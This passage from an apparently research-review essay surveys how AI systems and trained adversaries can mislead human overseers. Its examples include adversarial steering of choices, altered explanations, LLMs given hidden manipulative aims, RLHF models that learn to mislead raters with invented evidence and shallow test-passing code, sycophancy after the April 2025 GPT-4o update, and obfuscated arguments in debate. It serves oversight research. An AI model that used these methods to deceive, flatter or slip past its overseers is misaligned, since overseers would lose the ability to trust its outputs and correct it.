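Training the adversary directly on people would take too long. For the first task below, Dezfouli and colleagues tried 18 combinations of settings and trained each for up to 900,000 steps. If every step needed a choice from a person and each person made 100 choices, a single combination would require up to 9,000 people.

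### Three tasks

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and earned a cent whenever a smiling face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The network learned from 484 people who had done the task for *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019). When 157 new people faced the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time.

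The second task tested self-restraint. People saw 350 symbols and had to press the space bar for the common kind but hold back for the rare kind, which made up 10%. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and received no information about each person's responses. People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The researchers left out anyone with 32 or more errors in either condition, so the figures describe fairly careful people.

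The third task was an investment game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest any number of them. The experimenter tripled the investment and gave it to the adversary, which chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a selfish adversary to maximise its own earnings and a fair one to make the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. They tested the selfish one on 209 people and the fair one on 155. The selfish adversary earned significantly more than either the fair one or one that repaid at random, and the fair adversary produced the smallest gap between the players' earnings.

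These tasks are much simpler than judging a program or an argument. But they show that a system can shift people's choices while following rules that seem to prevent this, such as requiring equal rewards or a fixed number of rare events.

### What the adversaries' strategies revealed

Dezfouli and colleagues ran further simulations to find out what the adversaries had learned. In the first task, the adversary tended to place the target's rewards where the person would find them and the other square's rewards where the person would miss them. All the feedback was true, but people saw a misleading sample of it. Someone who tallied it carefully would still have concluded that the target was more likely to give a reward.

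An overseer who judges a system's reliability by checking some cases has the same problem if the system can predict which ones they will check. This is a reason to choose the cases at random.

In the second task, the adversary put more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes on them. It kept them spread out, presumably because a cluster would have put people on their guard. An agent that chooses when to ask for permission has similar control over timing.

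The selfish adversary in the investment game made generous repayments at first, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair adversary also built trust early, because it had to encourage larger investments before it could equalise earnings. If a person invests x units, the two players earn the same in that round only if the adversary repays 2x - 10. An investment of 10 therefore requires a repayment of 10, which leaves each player with 20. If the investment is below 5, the person earns more than the adversary even when the adversary repays nothing.

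### Why a textbook model of learning was a poor guide

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary for the first task against Q-learning, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards. After each choice, a Q-learner updates its estimate V of the chosen option's value to V + α(r - V), where r is the reward and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. The estimate for the other option stays the same.

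The adversary designed for Q-learning made Q-learners choose the target 73.4% of the time. Against the network trained on human behaviour, it reached only 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary designed for that network. That second adversary reached only 55.2% against Q-learners. All these figures come from simulations.

The adversaries' strategies suggest why. If one square never gives a reward, a Q-learner's estimate for it falls towards zero, and even occasional rewards keep the estimate for the other square higher. So the adversary trained on Q-learning gave the target only a few rewards in the first half of the task and gave the other square none. People have habits that the Q-learning formula leaves out. For example, some tend to alternate, and return to the target after trying the other square once without a reward. The adversary trained on human data took advantage of such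 habits, although the simulations don't show how much each one mattered.

A competition using the same task supports this explanation. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) invited researchers to submit rules for assigning the rewards and tested the rules on thousands of people. According to Technion UK (2025), a schedule based on CATIE did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning. CATIE is a model that combines several human tendencies, such as following trends and repeating earlier choices.

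But steering people doesn't require a fitted model. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) describes an entry based on a hunch that people like regularity. It rewarded the target in a predictable pattern and broke the pattern whenever someone strayed. People chose the target 69.8% of the time, more than with any other entry and almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli's adversary. They earned about 25 rewards each, no more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

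Much of this effect came from responding to each person's choices. In *Behind RaCaS*, Shani-Narkiss reports that the best schedule the team fixed in advance reached only about 64%. With a trained adversary, researchers can also apply the same method to a new task without first having a good hunch.

### Where the surrogate is most likely to be wrong

The framework's main technical weakness is that the network learns from ordinary behaviour, while the adversary creates unusual situations. For instance, people in the original data may rarely have met a long run of rewards followed by a long stretch with none, so the network has little basis for predicting what they would do. Researchers call the resulting mistakes extrapolation error.

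The search makes this worse because it looks for inputs with large predicted effects, and some predictions are large only because they are wrong. Suppose 1,000 inputs have no effect on people, but the surrogate's predictions contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest predicted effect will be about 16 points.

In the first task, the adversary got 76.4% against the network and 70% against people, so the effect above 50% was about a quarter smaller than predicted. In the investment game, it also did slightly worse with people than in simulation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the people in the original data and those in the test may be partly responsible. Extrapolation error would have the same result, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

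To limit the problem, Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks. Their supplement lists between 3 and 10 units for each task. A small network has less capacity to learn accidental patterns that would mislead it in new situations. They also propose adding the results of each test to the training data, retraining the network and repeating. They expect this to work in many cases but did not try it.

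As with altered images, testing people only on inputs that the surrogate predicts will be harmful can't reveal weaknesses that the surrogate misses. Researchers could estimate how common these weaknesses are by also testing a random sample of inputs that the surrogate predicts will be harmless.

### Altered explanations

Overseers often see an explanation alongside an AI system's recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether a surrogate could be used to find explanations that change people's decisions without changing the recommendation. People judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a text was biased or toxic. The explanations showed how much each feature of the case, such as a person's occupation, had supposedly contributed to the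 AI's recommendation.

Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small network for each task to predict them. Some of these people had seen explanations with randomly hidden or exaggerated features, which should reduce the networks' errors on unusual inputs. The networks predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly. Li and Yin then searched for explanations that would lead people to a chosen decision while still supporting the AI's recommendation.

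Decisions became significantly less fair in three of the four tasks, on one of two measures, when explanations were altered to make people treat two groups, such as men and women, differently. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks when explanations were altered to help people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. People found both kinds of altered explanation about as transparent and useful as ordinary ones.

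The effects were uneven, and similar ratings don't prove that nobody noticed anything odd. The surrogates were still useful even though they got at least a fifth of decisions wrong. An overseer's satisfaction with an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the explanation is sound.

### A hidden aim without a fitted surrogate

A language model has already learned a great deal about people from text, so it may not need a separate model of human behaviour. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The decisions involved purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, and people rated all four before and after the conversation.

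One version of the assistant tried to help. A second secretly aimed to steer people towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Assistant | Shifted to a harmful option: purchases | Shifted to a harmful option: emotional problems |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and named tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

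The study's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8% for the helpful assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim, but the conclusion is still that the list of tactics made no measurable difference.

However, both manipulative assistants, with and without the list, knew the person's personality scores and had instructions to consider their vulnerabilities. The groups were also small, with about 40 people making three decisions each, so the comparison between the two has a margin of error of at least 12 percentage points. The tactics could have made the assistant somewhat more or less effective without the study detecting it.

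A much larger experiment supports the same conclusion. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. One version was given only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive, while another was told to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt. In conversations about public policy, these techniques appeared in 8.8% of the first version's replies and 30.3% of the second's, but the two versions were about equally effective at changing beliefs and behaviour. The second version was more effective on one measure in conversations about investments and on one in conversations about health.

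Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less success. A monitor that counts manipulative phrases could therefore miss much of a system's influence. Participants in both experiments were forming their own preferences rather than checking an AI system's work, so overseers might be more resistant.

### General models of behaviour and simulated raters

A general model of human behaviour would save the time it takes to fit a new surrogate for every task. The best-known candidate is Centaur, a version of Meta's language model Llama that researchers trained further on data from psychology experiments. Pirolli (2025) writes in *Not Even Wrong* that the data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, and that Centaur predicted behaviour better than models designed for the individual tasks.

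In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out that predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses option A 50 times, notices that it has stopped giving rewards, and then chooses option B 50 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right on 98 of 99 predictions. But if the model made the choices itself, starting with A, it would keep choosing A even after the rewards stopped.

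Centaur had a milder form of this problem. In a task where the better option changed halfway through, it predicted choices more accurately than the original Llama, but adapted less well when it made the choices itself. In some runs it never adapted. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model rather than people, but Centaur also differed from people in two other tasks with human data.

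The adversary trains against choices that the surrogate generates, so if the surrogate repeats its choices more than people do, the adversary will learn to exploit a habit that people don't have. Dan and colleagues suggest comparing models of behaviour by how well they can be used to steer people, which would test a surrogate on the task it is used for.

Centaur has improved since. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) reports that recent versions produce data that are often hard to tell from human data, but adds that researchers must keep checking any such simulator against new human data. Pirolli and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), among others, object that matching people's behaviour doesn't show that a model thinks as people do. A surrogate only needs to predict people correctly, but one that reaches the same answers in a different way is more likely to go wrong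 in unfamiliar situations, and an adversary will push it into those situations.

Ordinary language models can also act as raters or users. They are cheap, and researchers can run thousands of them without exposing anyone to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found that the AI system used manipulative techniques more often with simulated users than with real people, probably because the simulated users behaved differently in conversation. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) looks for such differences by comparing how people and language models play a repeated game.

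A simulated rater from the same model family as the system under review may share its mistakes and so overlook errors that a person might catch. Simulated raters are therefore most useful for choosing which inputs to test on people first.

### Whether to publish the weaknesses

Research on human weaknesses is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both protection and attack. The argument for keeping some of it secret has four premises:

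1. A surrogate that can find a human weakness can also help someone exploit it.
2. Publication gives the surrogate or its findings to people who would misuse them, and may put the findings into the training data of future AI systems.
3. Those people and systems could not easily gain the same advantage in another way.
4. The harm they could do is greater than the benefit to overseers of knowing about the weakness.

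The experiments strongly support the idea that one surrogate can serve both purposes. Dezfouli and colleagues made a selfish adversary and a fair one by changing only the goal, and Li and Yin used the same networks to make decisions both less fair and more accurate. But a weakness found in one group may not carry over to another. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between people in India and people in the United Kingdom or the United States.

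The risk from training data is harder to judge because none of these studies tested whether reading about a weakness in a paper makes a model better at steering people. Even if such papers were kept secret, a model could still discover the same weakness through training that rewards approval.

The claim that attackers need the research is the easiest to dispute. Sabour and colleagues published the instructions for their manipulative assistants partly because a hidden aim was enough by itself and elaborate tactics added little. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that a strategy based on a hunch did as well as a trained adversary. But this objection is weaker for the results of an automated search, because such a search is meant to find weaknesses that nobody would have guessed.

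Whether publishing a weakness does more harm than good depends largely on whether there is a remedy. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that regulators need to know that subtle changes to a choice can harm people. Secrecy would also leave other organisations unaware that their overseers have the same weakness. But because a company can't fix the overseers themselves, it has to change the oversight protocol, and until it does, publication may help attackers more than defenders.

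Researchers don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. They could:

- publish the study design, the size of the effect and any remedy, but withhold the trained surrogate, the adversary and the most effective inputs;
- restrict access to records of people's decisions, since Li and Yin warn that others could use such data to build surrogates of their own;
- tell affected companies first and delay publication until they have had time to change their protocols;
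- put a marker in the text that lets AI developers exclude it from training data.

Restricting data would slow a determined attacker but not stop one, because Li and Yin needed only 42 to 80 people per task to train their surrogates. A marker works only if developers look for it, and it won't appear in other people's summaries of the research.

Researchers have mostly shared their data and materials so far. Dezfouli and colleagues posted their anonymised data online, and Akbulut and colleagues released their testing materials. That seems reasonable for laboratory games and general studies of persuasion. The case for secrecy is much stronger when a company trains a surrogate on its own approvers, because the surrogate would be useful to an attacker and of little scientific interest to others.

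Even then, outsiders need a way to check the company's conclusions, because a surrogate can be badly wrong. The company could give the surrogate to an independent evaluator under a confidentiality agreement. The evaluator could then test the surrogate's predictions on new people and publish only the miss rates.

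## Raters and judges misled by systems that seek their approval

Dezfouli and colleagues built their adversaries to steer people. RLHF is not designed to do this, but it can find weaknesses in raters that nobody was looking for. In red-teaming, researchers search for weaknesses deliberately. They pay people or train AI systems to make a judge accept a wrong answer, so that they can fix whatever let it through.

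When a system seeking approval accidentally finds a trick that misleads raters, no one reports it as a red-teamer would. Developers see only a higher approval score, which they can easily mistake for a better model.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF leads models to mislead real people. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

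In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to choose between two answers, and could see the passage and the model's argument. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers trained the reading model in separate runs with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of arguments about similar passages, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. They chose this number because people in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

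| Task and source of reward | Judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Miss rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues call the miss rate the "false positive rate". The main increases they report in it, 24.1% and 18.3%, are in percentage points. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed.

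Several checks rule out simpler explanations. The miss rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from a change in which questions the model failed. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the setup, so the result doesn't come from a few gullible people. The evaluators didn't try less hard either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less often.

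The programming figures also suggest that people became worse at telling correct programs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. Approval rose by 14.3 points and the error rate by 14.4. Since approving more correct programs would have lowered the error rate, practically all the extra approval must have gone to wrong ones. In signal detection terms, sensitivity fell, and a stricter criterion would not restore it.

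The reading results are harder to interpret. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or pieces of words, which is far more than most people can read in three minutes. Even before RLHF, people were wrong more than 40% of the time, and guessing would have made them wrong half the time. The model was a version of Llama 2, which was designed to take in at most 4,096 tokens. Unless the researchers found a way round this limit, the model could not process the whole of a typical passage either, so RLHF had more room to improve its arguments than its answers.

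### How the trained models misled people

Before RLHF, the reading model often exposed its wrong answers by contradicting itself. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. In Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment, many of the people who questioned GPT-3.5 reached the right answer by catching this kind of contradiction. After RLHF, the reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers. It still invented evidence, but the invented evidence was more relevant and convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics.

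Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote. After RLHF, which rewarded programs for passing simple tests, some incorrect programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, yet it looked more correct than the earlier model's attempt at the same problem, which passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests.

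Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it was little better than guessing on the RLHF model. A detector that catches deliberately planted faults may therefore miss faults that training introduces unintentionally.

### When training makes a bias worse

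*Machine Bullshit* (2025) later found a similar pattern in other kinds of text. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the same benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifications, unverified claims and "paltering", which means misleading people with true statements.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users who are wrong. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief with probability p. In idealised RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's reward and β, the strength of the training, is the inverse of the drift penalty λ. If m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among answers that agree with the user, m₀ is the average among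 answers that don't, and Z is the average among all answers, then

change in the probability of agreeing = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Rater bias therefore does the most damage where the model is unsure. Suppose m₁ is three times m₀. A model that endorsed a false belief 30% of the time will now endorse it 56% of the time, but one that endorsed it 1% of the time will rise only to 3%. So raters' bias towards agreement may be nearly harmless on questions the model knows well.

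More training can reverse the effect. Suppose every answer that corrects the user scores 1. Of the answers that agree, 99 in 100 score 0, but one is charming enough to score 6. Corrections score far higher on average, and at β = 0.1 training makes agreement rarer, because m₁ (1.01) is lower than m₀ (1.11). At β = 1, m₁ (5.0) is higher than m₀ (2.7), so agreement becomes more common. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested the model only after light training, would conclude that the ratings discouraged sycophancy.

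The formula describes an ideal that real training only approximates. But in Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often scored agreement higher than correction, and the gap between the two scores predicted whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had a very large number of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

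The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so every user who clicked one of these buttons became a rater. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

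OpenAI's standard evaluations before release gave favourable results, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

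The user trial was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. If people give a thumbs-up to answers that flatter them, a model trained on those ratings should do well in a trial that measures whether people like it. The expert testers noticed something because they compared the model with a standard of good behaviour instead of reporting whether it pleased them.

OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode is weaker evidence about the cause than Wen and colleagues' study, though it better shows that an experienced developer can overlook the problem. OpenAI has since said it will treat behavioural problems as reasons to block a release, even when the user figures look good.

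### Debaters paid to mislead a judge

Most deliberate tests with human judges have used debate. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI agents to compete by taking turns making short statements, after which a person decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hoped that a false claim would be easier to refute than to defend, because the opponent can point to the step where an argument fails and the judge has to check only that step.

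In theory, with perfect debaters, a judge who can do only quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Real debaters and judges are imperfect, so a team at OpenAI spent the second half of 2019 trying to find ways for non-expert evaluators to get correct answers from experts. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the work. People played all the roles, and one debater had to defend a wrong answer.

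Dishonest debaters found that they could win by being ambiguous. Suppose one claims that there are five primes between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater splits the claim into two parts, saying that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if challenged on the first part, and 5 and 7 if challenged on the second. Each reply is defensible by itself, because "between" may or may not include the end points, and the judge may never notice that 5 was counted twice.

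To fix this, the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, one that hasn't yet seen the challenge, and quote its answer to the judge. The copy has to answer whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5 without knowing which part of the claim is under attack. If it says yes, the total counts 5 twice, and if it says no, the first part is false.

Experiments with human debaters can only imitate the procedure, because a person can't be copied in this way, as an AI system can. UK AISI notes that more recent human experiments have left out cross-examination, and lists replicating its benefit as an open problem.

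Even with this repair, dishonest debaters had another way to win. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often construct an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Suppose one step of a 100-step argument is wrong. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false without knowing which step fails, and challenging a random step has only a 1% chance of finding the error. Cross-examination doesn't help if the dishonest debater doesn't know where the error is either.

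The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument that an opponent calls flawed, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound one. The judge also can't accept every argument whose steps survive a few challenges, because most obfuscated arguments would pass. Barnes and Christiano had no remedy, and they call the problem a possible "important quantitative limitation" of debate in their post (quoted from BlueDot Narrated's audio version, *Debate Update*). A newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to avoid the problem, but UK AISI's agenda describes the protocol as untested.

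Red-teaming here exposed a weakness that a comparison of average accuracy might have missed. A judge who is right in most debates can still be helpless against one kind of argument, and a debater rewarded for winning has a reason to find it.

### How accurate judges have been

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write one argument for the right answer to a question about a long text and one for a wrong answer. Judges who hadn't read the whole text were no more likely to choose the right answer with these arguments than without them. A follow-up that added a round of rebuttals found no benefit either.

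*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) let human debaters argue for longer and show the judge short quotations from the text. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025), the COVID-19 experiment, also used AI debaters.

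| Experiment | Debaters | Human judges' accuracy with debate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | People, one or two turns | No measurable gain | Same questions without arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | People, several turns | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| Khan and colleagues | Language models | 88% | 60% without arguments |
| Rahman and colleagues | Language models | About 70% | About 60% with consultancy |

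These results shouldn't be ranked by the size of the gain because their baselines differ, as the last column shows. Khan and colleagues measured a 28-point gain over having no help, while Michael and colleagues measured a 10-point gain over hearing one expert.

How easily judges could check the arguments probably explains much of the difference between the first experiment and the next two. Parrish and colleagues found that selected excerpts from the text improved accuracy, though arguments did not. In longer debates, an honest debater can respond to a misleading quotation by quoting the sentence that follows it. No single text can settle a claim about COVID-19, and judges already have opinions on the subject. Debate improved accuracy by about 15 points among judges with mainstream beliefs, but by only about 5 among sceptics.

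The debaters' skill also affects judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues attributed 46% of the errors in human debates to mistakes by the honest debater, which better debaters would make less often. In consultancy, 52% of errors occurred because the expert had hidden the relevant evidence, and better experts would hide it more successfully. Khan and colleagues likewise found that judges of debates became more accurate when both debaters were more persuasive.

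These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. The answer to a question about a story usually depends on a few sentences, so an honest debater can find the flaw in an argument and quote the sentences that prove it. Obfuscated arguments are harder to rebut because the honest debater knows that something is wrong but can't show where.

Debate also beats consultancy more easily when the expert is wrong half the time. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly, and judges of debates choose the correct answer 84% of the time, whether the model is right or wrong. They would catch 42 of its 50 errors but also reject 152 of its correct answers. Debate would then be better than accepting all the model's answers only if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one.

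Wen and colleagues' reading task combines the two lines of research. One of their reward models learned from judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected from people with no time limit. RLHF then optimised a single model's arguments for that reward, with no opponent to expose their flaws, and the miss rate rose by 24 points. Careful judgements therefore don't guarantee a safe training signal if no one argues the other side during training.

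### Persuasive AI systems

Persuasion studies usually have no correct answer, and they measure how far people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several leading AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

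AI shifted agreement by about 13 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did. Random members of the public shifted it by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. After two more sessions with a tool that let them study and practise against the AI, they reached 9.7 points, which was still about 4 points less than the AI.

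The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted one. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the number of inaccurate claims (a correlation of 0.05).

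AI also persuaded people to donate more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. It raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Truth also doesn't reliably have the advantage when people hear only one side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI models argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people rated the models that promoted a conspiracy as more informative. Large changes of mind were more common, though, when the AI argued against the theory. A later correction also reversed the false beliefs,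 which is some support for giving a judge the opposing case.

People seem much harder to influence covertly than openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

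The small effect could mean that people resisted the hidden arguments, or that the policy seldom came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. But an oversight protocol often does force people into one, since a judge has to read the system's case and a rater has to read its answer. The experiment with the open conversation is therefore the closer comparison for judges and raters.

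### Changed opinions and accepted errors

A rater who approves a program that doesn't work has made a mistake, but someone who becomes more favourable to a policy has not necessarily made one. Persuasion studies measure how far people's views move, while studies of oversight need to measure whether people end up with the wrong answer to a question that has a correct one.

The average shift in a judge's confidence can't be converted into an error rate. Suppose a judge accepts an answer when at least 50% confident in it. A push of 13 points doesn't change the decision if the judge starts at 30%, but it gets the answer accepted if the judge starts at 40%. A very persuasive system could therefore lead judges to reject fewer right answers (false alarms) but accept more wrong ones (misses), and a study that reports only the average shift would not show either change.

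Overseers can also check an AI's claims, whereas the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study weren't paid to find false ones. A persuasive explanation won't make a failed test pass. But checks can miss errors. In Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs passed tests that the programmers had written themselves. Checking also takes time. At two minutes per claim, verifying 37 claims from one conversation would take 74 minutes.

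A political campaign wants opinions to last until election day, so an effect that mostly disappears within a year is of limited use. Overseers are more vulnerable because their approval has to last only until they click a button. If an approver allows a command that deletes files and reconsiders ten minutes later, it is too late to stop the deletion.

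## How far the findings carry over to stronger models

Newer models have overtaken most of those in these experiments. Wen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2, and Recchia and colleagues' participants checked answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. Such results can guide future oversight only if the weaknesses that researchers find today are the ones that stronger models will come to rely on. That inference has three premises:

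1. Human psychology changes slowly, so overseers will still have today's weaknesses when stronger models arrive.
2. Current searches reach the important weaknesses, including those that are hard to find.
3. The people and conditions in the tests resemble real overseers and their work.

Even if all three are true, a more capable system might do better by exploiting a different weakness, so the gap in ability between the system and its overseer matters too.

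### How quickly overseers change

Some weaknesses do seem stable. Experimenters have reproduced the prevalence effect for two decades, with everything from letters to mammograms.

Skills can change faster. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews studies of doctors who use AI. In one, doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI became routine in their work and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a randomly assigned control group, so something other than AI may explain the drop. But if AI did cause it, a company that measures its code reviewers' miss rate only once, before giving them an AI assistant, could soon be relying on an outdated figure.

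### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose overseers catch all 300 bad items in a test. If their true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. In general, when n trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who might think a complication impossible because they had not yet seen it.

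The rule requires a lot of testing. If one permission prompt in a hundred is a seeded test, a company's approvers would have to answer 30,000 prompts and catch every dangerous command among the 300 tests before the company could put an upper bound of 1% on their miss rate.

The trials must also be independent. Showing 30 commands to ten people each produces 300 judgements, but if all ten people always react to a command in the same way, there are only 30 independent trials. The upper limit is then nearly 10%.

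A count of zero may also mean that nobody looked hard enough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to evidence about medical harms, advises researchers to ask how thorough the detection methods were. Seeded tests avoid this problem, but in ordinary work a miss is counted only if someone notices it later.

The most serious limit is that the 3/n rule applies only to the kinds of item in the sample. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of bad item, and overseers always miss one kind and catch the rest. A random sample of 300 items has a 74% chance of containing none of the kind they miss (0.999^300). The researchers would then conclude, correctly, that the miss rate is below 1% (it is 0.1%). But a system that had learned to produce only that kind would get past the overseers every time. Training for approval comes close to searching for such weaknesses, unlike the processes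 that cause surgical complications.

A deliberate search that finds no weakness is not conclusive either, because a better search may find one. Someone who had tried only the ordinary network in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, and not the robust ones, would have concluded that people were nearly immune to altered photographs.

The premise that current searches find the important weaknesses therefore has the least support of the three. Positive findings carry over better than negative ones. If a weak model's outputs can trigger a human error, a stronger model can probably produce similar outputs, but it may also trigger errors that current searches can't.

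### From lay people to experts

Two studies of medical images suggest that experience protects people from wrong AI advice, but they differ on how much. In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, when the AI's suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers were right 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced readers 24.8% and very experienced readers 45.5%.

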